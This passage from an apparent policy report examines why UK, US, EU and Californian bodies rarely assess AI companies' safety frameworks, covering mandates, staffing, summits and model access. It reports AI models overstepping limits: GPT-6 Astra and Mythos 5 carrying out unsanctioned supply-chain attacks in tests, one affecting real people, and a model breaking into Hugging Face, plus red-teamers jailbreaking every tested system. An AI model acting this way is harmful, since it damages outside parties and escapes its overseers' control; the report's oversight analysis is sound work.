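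Ministers later became less forthcoming about legislation. In July, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered a question about statutory powers by citing the policy of regulating AI at the point of use. In October, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would add binding regulatory functions to AISI's "advisory role". Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, began the government's reply by citing the institute's commitment to "rigorous, scientific research". The following April, Narayan told MPs that AISI's role was to build an evidence base and inform government decisions.

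Under this arrangement, AISI produces findings and others act on them. In a Lords debate in January 2026, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, the government said that AISI's findings would inform the existing regulators. A safety framework is hard to place in this arrangement because it governs what a developer does before any regulated business has the model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many British regulators deal with some of AI's harms but no single body coordinates them, and complained that the law does not target the people who create and shape AI systems. So no British regulator was obviously filling the gap in AISI's remit.

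### What the MPs' report adds

*Guardrails for growth*, the November 2026 report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, treats the limits on AISI as a problem for the government to fix. The MPs called AISI's work "invaluable" but pointed out that it is not a regulator and that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI. They wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI's safety assessment differs from a company's.

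The committee's ten gaps include three that people tend to conflate when they say AISI lacks a mandate: the lack of legal powers to obtain models, the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims, and the lack of power to restrict or halt a deployment. Parliament could close one of these gaps without closing the others. For example, if AISI could demand any model, it could check a company's claim that the model was below a threshold, but it couldn't stop the release if the claim was false.

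Other countries have the verification gap too. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. That seems too strong for Britain and the US, where government institutes have tested models before release. But companies took part in those tests voluntarily, so an institute may be unable to check the claim it most doubts.

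The missing powers that the MPs identified matter a great deal for compliance review and model testing, but much less for content review. The bigger obstacle to content review is the first gap the committee named, the lack of any official definition of acceptable risk.

The MPs recommended a combination of measures, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention on AI safety. One reason for the convention is that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models and are, in the committee's words, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". Britain might struggle to force such a firm by law to hand over records, but a British official wouldn't need a law to comment on the firm's published framework.

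### Institutes in other countries

Britain's choice of a testing body was typical. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, an overview by the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes how the UK, the US and Singapore each set up a national body to evaluate threats from AI empirically and to promote research and regulation. More governments followed, and ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union, now belong to a network of such institutes, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose name fairly reflects its interests. When the members met in Seoul in July 2026, they compared evaluation tools and discussed the difficulty of testing AI agents, according to the AI Security Institute (2026). They had just finished their first joint guide to best practice.

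The American member, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that mainly works on measurement and technical standards. CAISI's cooperation with AI companies is also voluntary. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October 2025 that they were working with CAISI and AISI to evaluate and strengthen their safeguards.

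Jake Taylor, who established CAISI and now runs an AI company, thinks the capacity to check AI systems is falling behind what the systems can do. As a remedy, Taylor (2026) proposes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that systems be checked with public, standardised testing tools against safety benchmarks that outsiders can interpret. Like the institutes, he focuses on measuring the model. This is one former official's opinion, but it suggests that someone who had built such a body and was worried about weak oversight could still see the job mainly as testing.

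These similarities are consistent with the mandate explanation but are only weak evidence for it. If every institute has roughly the same mandate and none regularly publishes reviews of frameworks, the mandate might be the cause, or the institutes might share some other reason for not publishing them. An institute explicitly told to review frameworks would be a better comparison.

### What AISI could have done without new powers

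The lack of power does prevent some reviews. AISI has no right to demand the internal records that would show whether OpenAI complied with its own duty to halt in August 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI also cannot compel companies to share their models.

OpenAI's framework is on its website, so AISI did not need permission to read it and ask whether the duty to halt was too easy to lift. METR and several academics compared or criticised frameworks without legal powers or a government remit.

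AISI's remit can hardly have kept it away from company policies altogether, because it chose to work on safety frameworks. In September 2024, a month after setting out plans for research on safety cases, it announced an invitation-only conference for companies and researchers to "accelerate the design and implementation" of frameworks. The staff paper on how to write a framework followed in February 2025.

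In October 2026, AISI went further with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. The post set out which technical practices the institute thought AI companies most urgently needed, and how it would work with industry and others to develop them. It came out on the same day as Narayan's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), which is weak evidence that ministers were comfortable with AISI taking this role. An institute that can recommend practices to developers in general isn't obviously barred from saying that one developer's framework omits them.

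MPs had already seen that publicity could partly substitute for legal power. In May 2024, the Commons science committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused to give officials early access to its models, and to report the company's justification. Meeting this request, which Wired-Gov reproduces, would not have required a new law, only that officials knew which developers had refused and were willing to name them.

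The remit better explains why one part of content review was missing, the judgment of whether a framework is good enough. That judgment requires someone to decide how much risk the public should bear, and the founding paper left such decisions to the government. AISI's scientists could reasonably have thought that they shouldn't decide what risk was acceptable, and ministers, who could have decided, did not.

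But many of the questions a reviewer would ask are technical. A specialist can judge whether two testers would agree that a model has crossed a threshold, or whether a proposed safeguard would stop a known kind of attack, without deciding how many deaths are tolerable. AISI had an advantage over outside reviewers on such questions. Officials argued in its founding paper that only governments can run some evaluations, because national security work requires very sensitive knowledge. The same knowledge would help a reviewer judge whether a company had set its biological weapons threshold in the right place, although AISI might not have been able to publish its reasons.

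A less formal obstacle is that the AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government, and describes itself as a research organisation "in the heart of the UK government". When METR criticises a framework, readers take it as METR's opinion. If AISI did the same, companies and journalists would probably report that the British government had criticised an American company's safety policy, and officials might want a minister to clear the criticism first. This is an inference from AISI's position within government. It would give AISI a reason for caution without limiting its mandate, and would help to explain why its staff wrote about frameworks in general terms, which need less clearance.

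### The case for not endorsing a framework

AISI may also have had good reasons to avoid evaluating individual companies' frameworks. If it had publicly approved OpenAI's framework in 2025, OpenAI could have cited that approval in its defence after one of its models broke into Hugging Face the following summer. MPs would have asked AISI why it had missed the weakness. The British government would have taken some of the blame for the company's mistake, even though AISI had no power to inspect the company or make it change anything.

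AISI's lack of powers strengthens this argument. A regulator that approves a safety plan can usually check whether the company follows it and withdraw approval if it doesn't, but AISI can do neither unless the company cooperates. Customers might still treat a favourable review as a kind of licence, and the company would have little reason to correct them.

Approval would also go out of date, because companies revise their frameworks often and a new version may be weaker. A company could keep citing AISI's approval after removing the passage that AISI liked most. AISI could put a date and version number on its review, but people who heard about the review second-hand might not notice them.

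Companies have already used government testing as an endorsement. Google cited AISI's testing when defending itself over Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the testing had no bearing on whether the company had published its report on time. Mentioning a government institute still made Google's answer sound more reassuring. A favourable review of its framework would have been much more useful to the company.

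Campaigners worry about outside assessment for similar reasons. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of third-party assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people, and could miss the most important ways harm happens. The group is arguing for careful design, not for governments to avoid assessments, and it does not speak for officials.

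### How far officials have stated this motive

The clearest official statement of the wish not to certify AI models is in AISI's founding paper, where officials wrote that AISI would not designate systems as safe or take responsibility for releases. They gave a technical reason in the same passage. Evaluations might not find the limits of a model's capabilities or establish that its safeguards work, and AISI shouldn't call a model safe if it couldn't be sure. Officials didn't mention worries about marketing or about taking the blame.

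Officials would presumably have been at least as reluctant to certify a framework, since it covers models that don't exist yet and so involves even more uncertainty. This is an inference, because no minister or AISI official appears to have publicly said they avoided reviewing frameworks for fear of endorsing companies. The closest explicit statement is the disclaimer on METR's list of frameworks, but METR is not part of any government.

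Officials also wanted confidentiality to prevent manipulation. The British technology trade association techUK (2024) reported in February that AISI would not publish its methods or detailed results for this reason. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass them. This concern applies less easily to frameworks, which are already public, but a company that knew how officials would assess its framework could improve the wording without changing its practices.

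Ministers, at least, did not behave as if they feared endorsing companies. Clark welcomed Google's framework in Parliament without publishing any assessment of it, as the government had earlier welcomed the companies' promises at Seoul. A company can quote such praise as it would an endorsement, but the public learns nothing about whether the framework deserves it. The UK government also advertised leading AI companies' support for its new institute in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, which named Google DeepMind as a partner.

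Perhaps the scientists at AISI were more careful to avoid endorsing companies than the ministers they worked for. That would explain why the praise came from Parliament and the guidance from the institute. It would also mean that reluctance to endorse was AISI's habit rather than British government policy.

The argument is weakest as an explanation for the lack of criticism, because a company has nothing to advertise in a critical review. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published many unflattering findings about named models. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. In October, AISI published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack during one of the institute's own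 tests. Since AISI was willing to publish these findings, it could also have pointed out a badly drafted threshold in a safety framework.

Even a programme that only criticised frameworks could endorse some companies by omission. If AISI criticised five companies' frameworks and said nothing about a sixth, readers might conclude that the sixth had passed. AISI could reduce this problem by asking the same questions about every framework and publishing the answers without an overall grade. It could also continue to publish criteria and leave readers to apply them, as the government did in 2023. This avoids endorsing anyone, but applying the criteria is the hardest part of the work.

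With the warnings in its founding paper, AISI could already report what a company's model did without vouching for the model. It could have attached the same warnings to comments on a framework, such as a question about the loose wording of OpenAI's duty to halt. OpenAI could not have used such comments as a certificate of safety, and AISI would not have needed new powers to publish them.

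## Staff, budgets and where the technical effort went

AISI would have needed staff who understood both the models and the safety frameworks to write comments like these. If governments rarely evaluated the frameworks because they lacked such staff, evaluations should have become more common as they hired them.

### Britain's hundred specialists

In June 2023, the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had one AI researcher, according to the *Fourth progress report* (2024) of the AI Security Institute (AISI). Later that year, DSIT told Parliament that it had 14, all in the Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's forerunner. AISI had over 30 technical researchers by May 2024. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that it had roughly 250 employees by August 2025, about 90 of them technical staff. DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026)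 gives the latest official figure, over 100 technical staff. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports only about 100 employees in total, but that figure probably covers just the technical staff.

The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million a year. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies to work there. The institute surely lost some recruits because of the pay limit, but it still hired people who had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

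Britain's hundredfold increase in specialists is a useful test because it compares one country at different levels of expertise. Officials published general guidance for AI companies at several points during that growth, but there is no sign that they ever published a review of a named company's framework. The comparison is imperfect because Britain also changed its government and AISI's remit during this period, but if a lack of expertise had been the main obstacle, the increase should have made more difference.

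Britain in June 2023 is an example of very low capacity. No frameworks existed until that September, but one adviser could hardly have kept up with a dozen of them while also advising ministers on everything else to do with AI. The New York Times describes many governments as still lacking the technical understanding to police AI, so a lack of expertise remains a plausible explanation for why those governments rarely evaluated the frameworks.

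### Washington, Brussels and Sacramento

The American institute, CAISI, is much smaller. Congress gave it $10 million of the $55 million set aside for AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to House members (2026) who wrote to colleagues asking for more. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that a loan from a government technology fund brings this year's total to about $15 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. If AISI still employs about 250 people, that implies CAISI has at most about 80, though this is not an official headcount.

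Pay probably doesn't explain the difference in size. IFP budgets $195,200 for each technical employee, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and AISI's pay limit is about $195,000. CAISI can pay senior researchers more under special rules. The bigger problem is that CAISI can't afford many people at that salary. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked, and the president requested $27 million for 2027. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reports.

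CAISI has few staff, but they include some of the strongest technical people in Washington, among them Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. They could have read and criticised a framework. Since June 2026, however, they haven't been free to publish even their findings about models. On 26 June, Budd (2026), a US senator, wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. Transformer states as fact that the administration stopped it. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described CAISI as "tiny", with no permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center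 for AI safety* (2026).

CAISI's silence after that order is weak evidence about its expertise. The earlier period is more informative, because CAISI was publishing assessments of models at the time and could presumably have published something about frameworks too.

The European Commission's AI Office in Brussels employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. These figures come from a 2026 reply to a member of the European Parliament by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, cited in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

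The AI Office found it harder to hire than AISI did. Transformer reported in autumn 2025 that the office advertised lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 and recruited so slowly that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. The office can hire only EU citizens, whereas AISI can take nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. At least two of the office's staff left for AISI that year. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 people.

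California's numbers are much smaller still. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) sets out the governor's proposal for implementing SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services would get two positions and $618,000 a year for this work, compared with three positions in the same budget to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations. The state's Department of Justice would get eight positions and $2.2 million in the first year to implement SB 53.

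The two people at Emergency Services would set up one channel for reporting serious AI incidents and another for companies to confidentially submit summaries of their risk assessments. Neither task involves reviewing the substance of what companies submit. The agenda doesn't describe the eight jobs at the Department of Justice, but because the department brings lawsuits, at least some of them would probably go to lawyers. The legislature's staff recommended leaving both proposals open for now, so all of these positions are only proposed.

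### What the specialists did with their time

AISI's staff mostly tested models. Narayan told Parliament that AISI had tested over 30 models from leading companies between its creation in November 2023 and October 2025, or more than one a month. DSIT's accounts, published in July 2026, still give the figure as "more than 30", so the true number is probably higher by now.

Each test takes a lot of skilled work. IFP explains that a model's performance increasingly depends on scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. Evaluators have to try many scaffolding setups to find the best a model can do. They then read through hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check, for example, whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. They have to repeat much of this work for each new model.

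AISI's testing produced results that nobody could have got from reading a document. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, which drew on two years of research, AISI reported that it could get past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. But its experts needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, up from minutes several generations of models earlier. AISI also found that models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from under 10% two years earlier.

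Companies used some of these findings. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that simulates attackers, told The New York Times that developers try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

AISI also built Inspect, a free software platform for running such tests, and it studies how to keep AI systems under control and how they influence people. None of the seven example research areas it has published is company policy. Its long paper on safety frameworks has three named authors. Others at AISI worked on safety cases, but judging by what it published, frameworks took up a small share of its effort.

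### Testing a model or reading the document

There is a good argument that a government with a hundred specialists gains more by having them test models than read frameworks. Anyone can read a framework, but very few people outside a company can test its model before release. Testing can also show that a company is wrong about its own product. If a framework promises strong safeguards, six hours of trying to break them will reveal more about their strength than rereading the promise. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

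Frameworks are also an uncertain guide to what companies will do. Someone who studied only OpenAI's published framework in August 2026 would have missed the company's newest rules for training runs.

Only a company's safety framework states what the company will do after a bad test result. Davies's team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips, but the test can't show whether six hours is acceptable. Someone has to decide how long safeguards should hold against a skilled attacker, and what the company must do if they fail sooner. It might have to delay the release, restrict who can use the model, or just fix that weakness and carry on. An official who has never assessed the company's framework won't know whether a worrying test result will lead to any action.

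By the time an institute can test a model, the company has already paid to train it and usually wants to release it. A weak rule is easier to change a year earlier, when nobody yet knows which product a stronger one would delay.

AISI recognised early that testing models had limits. In its 2024 progress report, it wrote that many risks would come from how people deploy a model rather than from the model itself. It responded by starting a programme to make society more resilient, which was sensible but different from examining companies' deployment plans.

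On balance, testing deserved most of the specialists' time, but that doesn't mean frameworks deserved almost none. How much they deserved depends on how long a review would have taken.

### An illustrative estimate

Outside researchers have graded AI companies' safety frameworks against a list of 65 criteria. If a government used the same list to grade the twelve frameworks that METR counted in 2025, it would need to make 12 × 65 = 780 judgements. At an assumed 20 minutes each, these would take one grader 260 hours. Two graders working independently, so that they could compare their answers, would need 520 hours in total, or about a third of one person's working year of roughly 1,600 hours.

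The 20-minute figure is an assumption, and the real time would vary a great deal. A grader can quickly see whether a framework names a threshold for biological weapons, but several experts might need a few days to decide whether the threshold is in the right place. The estimate also leaves out the time needed to settle disagreements, write up the results, get a minister's clearance and regrade a framework when the company revises it.

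But the conclusion would hold even if each judgement took two hours. The work would then come to 3,120 hours, or about two people for a year, and AISI has over 100 technical staff. Under the original assumption, the review would take one person a third of a year. At the top of AISI's ordinary pay range, that is less than £50,000 in salary, or under 0.1% of its annual budget. The share would be larger for CAISI. At IFP's figure of about $350,000 for the full annual cost of a technical employee, the review would take a little under 1% of its $15 million.

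The same 520 hours would take up about a sixth of the combined working year of the two people at California's Office of Emergency Services, and neither might know enough about biology or hacking to do the review well. So a staff shortage could easily explain why a small office didn't review the frameworks' content, but it's a poor explanation for AISI.

### Why checking the evidence would cost far more

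All of this covers only what a reader can judge from the published text. If a company writes "we secure our model weights against sophisticated attackers", a grader can tell from the text that the commitment exists and how precise it is. To check whether the claim is true, a reviewer would have to see how the company stores the weights, who can access them, what happened in past break-in attempts and whether staff follow the rules when they are busy.

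To continue the illustration, suppose that 20 of the 65 criteria need this kind of checking, and that each takes two people a week per company. The resulting 240 checks would take 18,000 hours, or about eleven people working for a year, which is roughly 35 times the work of grading the text. Losing eleven specialists to this work would be noticeable even at AISI, and California would need more than five times the staff that the governor proposed for Emergency Services.

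Getting the evidence would take up some of the assumed week. The company has to find the records, its lawyers have to agree to release them, and the government has to store them securely. The reviewers then have to work out what is missing. It isn't clear how much AISI already sees. The New York Times reports that its researchers don't receive information about how companies train their top models, while AISI advertises "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if companies explain their general methods but withhold the details, which a compliance reviewer would need.

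This work also requires a different mix of people. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 posts in 2027 to strengthen enforcement of the AI Act. The Commission wants people who can test models, as AISI does, but also auditors who can find where a system falls short of legal requirements, and security specialists who can inspect how a company protects its model weights. It wants experts in particular dangers, such as chemical weapons or loss of control over AI. It is also recruiting lawyers with experience of investigations, paralegals to manage case files, and operations staff to notice when a company misses a deadline or contradicts itself.

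An excellent machine-learning researcher may have none of these other skills, so the expertise explanation is stronger for compliance review than for content review. Governments hired many people who could get past a chatbot's safeguards and seem to have hired fewer who could audit the company that made it. But because a body set up to test models will naturally hire testers, this may be as much a result of the institutes' mandates as a cause of their silence.

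### Well-staffed and thinly staffed governments

Of these governments, Britain had the most specialists working on frontier models and the most money for them. It also published the most general advice about frameworks, which is some sign that staffing matters. But AISI published about as little as its much smaller American counterpart on whether a particular company's framework was good enough. If a lack of expertise were the main reason governments rarely evaluated frameworks, Britain should have published reviews of named frameworks while Washington and Sacramento published few or none.

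Four bodies are too few for a statistical comparison, and they differ in too many other ways. AISI had the staff but no legal powers. The AI Office had a law to enforce, but its power to demand information from companies took effect only in August 2026, and it was still recruiting. CAISI had a small, able team and then lost its freedom to publish. California's staffing plans date from 2026, so they can't explain earlier events.

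The British case shows that a government can have plenty of technical experts and still not review the frameworks, so expertise alone isn't sufficient. It may still be necessary, and nothing here shows that a government with one AI adviser could have reviewed them properly. The most informative case would be a small, poorly funded government that reviewed the frameworks anyway, or one that reviewed them soon after hiring specialists while its powers and its relations with the companies stayed the same.

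## Summit negotiations and dependence on company goodwill

Britain had specialists who could have reviewed the frameworks, but it also wanted the companies that wrote them to sign summit agreements and provide access to their models before release. Either aim could have made officials reluctant to criticise a company in public. The need for signatures ends with the summit, but an institute that tests every new model needs the companies' cooperation for each release.

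### What Clifford told MPs about Bletchley

Matt Clifford, a technology investor, was one of the prime minister's two representatives for the Bletchley summit. On 8 November 2023, six days after it ended, he and Emran Mian, a director general at the technology department, gave evidence to MPs. The transcript, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), is a detailed first-hand account of how the organisers designed the summit.

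Clifford said the organisers decided early that the first day would be "broad and inclusive" and cover general approaches to identifying and reducing risk. China took part fully. All 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which the organisers had to keep "relatively high-level". Clifford considered it an achievement that the US and China agreed even on a description of frontier AI, which had been contentious.

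On the second day, the technology secretary chaired a session for ministers from all 28 countries, while the prime minister chaired another for "like-minded" countries only (the G7 members plus Singapore, South Korea and Australia). Nine companies joined the prime minister's session and agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Clifford said the organisers had always planned a separate session because it concerned "quite intrusive safety testing" and Chinese and western AI companies served different markets.

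The organisers seem to have expected a large group to agree only on general language, so they took the more demanding work to a smaller one. This supports the idea that summit texts were vague because so many participants had to agree on them. Inviting fewer countries got the organisers a more specific promise, but it wasn't binding either. Clifford told MPs that, in theory, the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

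The smaller group would also have been a natural place to discuss the safety policies that companies had published at the UK's request just before the summit. Neither Clifford nor Mian mentioned those policies in the hearing, and no MP asked about them.

Mian and Clifford both talked about oversight mainly as testing. Mian said that relying solely on the companies gave officials "pause for thought", because the companies were rushing to market and would be checking their own work. He wanted the government to learn to evaluate models itself. Clifford hoped that testing would eventually produce common standards for calling a model safe. He argued that a company building something unusually powerful should face "unusual scrutiny", and gave access for testing as an example.

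The witnesses had few chances to discuss company policies because the MPs spent much of the session on whether existing regulators had enough power. Still, the omission suggests that officials didn't think they had to assess the policies.

### Donelan's account of the published policies

Five weeks later, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, did bring up the policies. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) hearing of 13 December, she told MPs that she had asked the companies to publish them and that they had done so. She said nobody had seen all the top companies' policies before. The government had published its own guide so that people could "compare and contrast" the policies, "to push for a move to the top". She added that "this should not all be on Government".

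This is some of the clearest evidence that the government deliberately chose disclosure. Donelan described how disclosure could work without official grades. Companies would publish, other people would compare what they published, and the laggards would improve. She was also explaining why the government had no AI bill, so she had a reason to present publication as an achievement. Her plan depended on someone making the comparisons well enough for companies to care about the result.

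The 2023 policies also help test whether summit negotiations explain the lack of evaluation. A small group of leading companies each wrote its own policy, so the government had no common wording to negotiate with Chinese or Emirati firms. Yet there is no sign that it published an assessment of any of these policies, so something other than the breadth of the later Seoul agreement must have discouraged it from doing so.

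### How the Seoul text attracted so many companies

Clifford told MPs in November 2023 that Chinese and western AI companies were in "two separate universes". Six months later, the UK and South Korea persuaded companies from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates to sign the same document.

The companies could all sign because the text didn't require them to agree on anything measurable. Each company chose its own thresholds and decided how far to involve outsiders. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* describes an exception to the promise of transparency that let a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". In practice, the company itself would usually decide whether the exception applied.

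We would expect this sort of wording if the hosts wanted as many signatures as possible. But a smaller group of American companies might have insisted on the same freedom, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks with their own thresholds and had little reason to accept somebody else's. A researcher would need the successive drafts, or the recollections of people who negotiated them, to find out which phrases the hosts loosened and for whom.

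Officials valued the breadth of the agreement. On the day it was announced, Computer Weekly asked the technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, given reports that companies weren't providing the model access they had promised at Bletchley. A spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and that, by including companies from the US, Europe, the United Arab Emirates and China, they set a precedent for global standards. The department had answered a question about the adequacy of the commitments by describing who had signed them. A press office could hardly have said much else on the first day of a summit, but the answer fits the summit explanation.

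### Why the summits produced no joint reviewer

The breadth of participation is a good explanation for why nobody set up an international body to grade the frameworks. The countries would have had to agree on its members and its standard of acceptable risk. Eventually, foreign reviewers would also have given some government's own company a low grade. The hosts avoided these disputes by not including a reviewer.

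The countries created one joint body at Bletchley, the expert panel behind the international scientific report on AI. Clifford told MPs that each of the 28 governments would nominate experts, so that all could take part equally. Aaron Bell, an MP on the committee, noted that the panel would not make recommendations. Those terms made the panel acceptable to governments that disagreed about a great deal, but they also left it badly placed to tell a company that its framework wasn't good enough.

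The summits themselves might have done some of this evaluation. Clifford told MPs that the next two, after six and twelve months, would be checkpoints on whether countries were living up to what they had agreed at Bletchley. He said that South Korea and France had accepted them as AI safety summits, but that the hosts would decide the content. He was leaving after the hearing to hand over to the French negotiating team.

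France then left the companies' frameworks off the programme of the Paris summit. The deadline for publishing them had passed a year before the New Delhi summit in February 2026. To ask about the frameworks there, India would have had to reopen a subject that France had dropped.

The breadth of summit participation is a much less convincing reason for a single government's silence. A British or American official didn't need China's consent to read Meta's framework and comment on it. The British government also didn't always put summit harmony first, since it refused to sign the Paris declaration.

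A defender of the summit explanation could reply that public criticism would have discouraged companies from signing. Four more companies joined between the Seoul and Paris summits, two of them Chinese. If a British minister had criticised the plans of Zhipu.ai, the first Chinese signatory, during that period, a company that was still deciding might have concluded that it was safer not to sign, since nobody could accuse a non-signatory of breaking a promise. Criticising only the signatories would have penalised the companies that had at least agreed to publish something.

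The need to win signatures plausibly explains why officials avoided criticising companies in 2024, but it explains less afterwards. METR's list of what signatories have published has the same twenty names as the British government's page had just before the Paris summit, so recruitment seems to have stopped around then. Officials should then have felt freer to criticise. But when an MP asked about Google's compliance in July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark still gave no verdict. Google had signed at the first opportunity and was unlikely to withdraw over one parliamentary answer. Officials may have been thinking about future agreements, but that would mean they were worried about the companies' goodwill in general, not about signatures at a particular summit.

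### Access that depended on negotiation

AISI has no legal right to see a company's models, so officials had to negotiate access with each company. By November 2023, three leading developers had agreed in principle, but officials were still working out the details. Clifford called the agreements "very complex documents" because of the commercial, intellectual property and security issues. The government asked only for access in the form the public would have, not for the model weights. The companies promised not to use AISI's test questions to train future models.

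Officials were therefore negotiating access in the same weeks that they could have assessed the companies' newly published policies. That gave them a reason not to criticise the policies, and this explanation fits the timing better than the summit one. Clifford didn't tell MPs that anyone had held back criticism for this reason.

In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four developers it counted as having agreed to early testing had not yet provided access, according to Computer Weekly. Computer Weekly also noted that the Commons science committee raised concerns about such reports in its own report that May. When a journalist asked the technology department about the problem, it praised the Seoul agreement instead, as we would expect from officials who still needed those companies to cooperate.

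Voluntary access later seemed more reliable. On 8 July 2026, Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that AISI was already receiving recent core frontier models before deployment, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. He said legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach.

### The interruption of September 2026

Less than two months later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access. This was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Financial Times reported that similar American organisations did get access. Anthropic announced on 1 September that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government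 to extend access to other partners.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on 22 September. Kelly (2026), citing Politico, wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until American authorities had tested them.

The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior official told Politico the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model" and gave the companies' nationality as a reason. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day.

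On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access (Reuters, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Anthropic's case lasted about 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1. We can't tell from either figure when AISI's staff could start testing the models they had missed.

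The interruption confirms that AISI's access is fragile. But the request came from the White House, and the official's stated reason had nothing to do with AISI's publications, so the interruption doesn't show that companies punish criticism. Constantin (2026) had already reported in July, in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. So being polite to Anthropic would have done little to protect AISI's access in September.

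Fear of annoying Washington can't easily explain why British officials said so little about the frameworks in 2024 and 2025. Officials might have had more reason to avoid annoying Washington, for example by criticising an American company's framework, but this fear would have been strongest in 2026. It would also have been a fear of offending a government rather than a company.

AISI had published a report about Anthropic's previous Mythos model on 4 August, four weeks before the launch of Mythos 5.1. No source connects this report with the interruption, and the White House's request applied to OpenAI as well. The timing alone doesn't show that the report caused the interruption.

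### Whether an institute softened its criticism

The August report is more useful as evidence of how freely AISI could write. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI reported this even though it depended on Anthropic for access to its next model.

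AISI continued to publish criticism during and after the interruption, so if it was softening its findings to keep the companies happy, it was not suppressing them entirely. In September, while Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1, AISI reported unsanctioned attacks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations. On 23 October, twelve days after the news that access could resume, Anthropic released its own assessment of the August incident alongside AISI's further investigation.

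The August case is an imperfect test, because AISI had an incident of its own to explain. It had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses for general release were switched off. Outsiders had been affected and might have complained. Staying silent could have damaged the institute more than publishing did.

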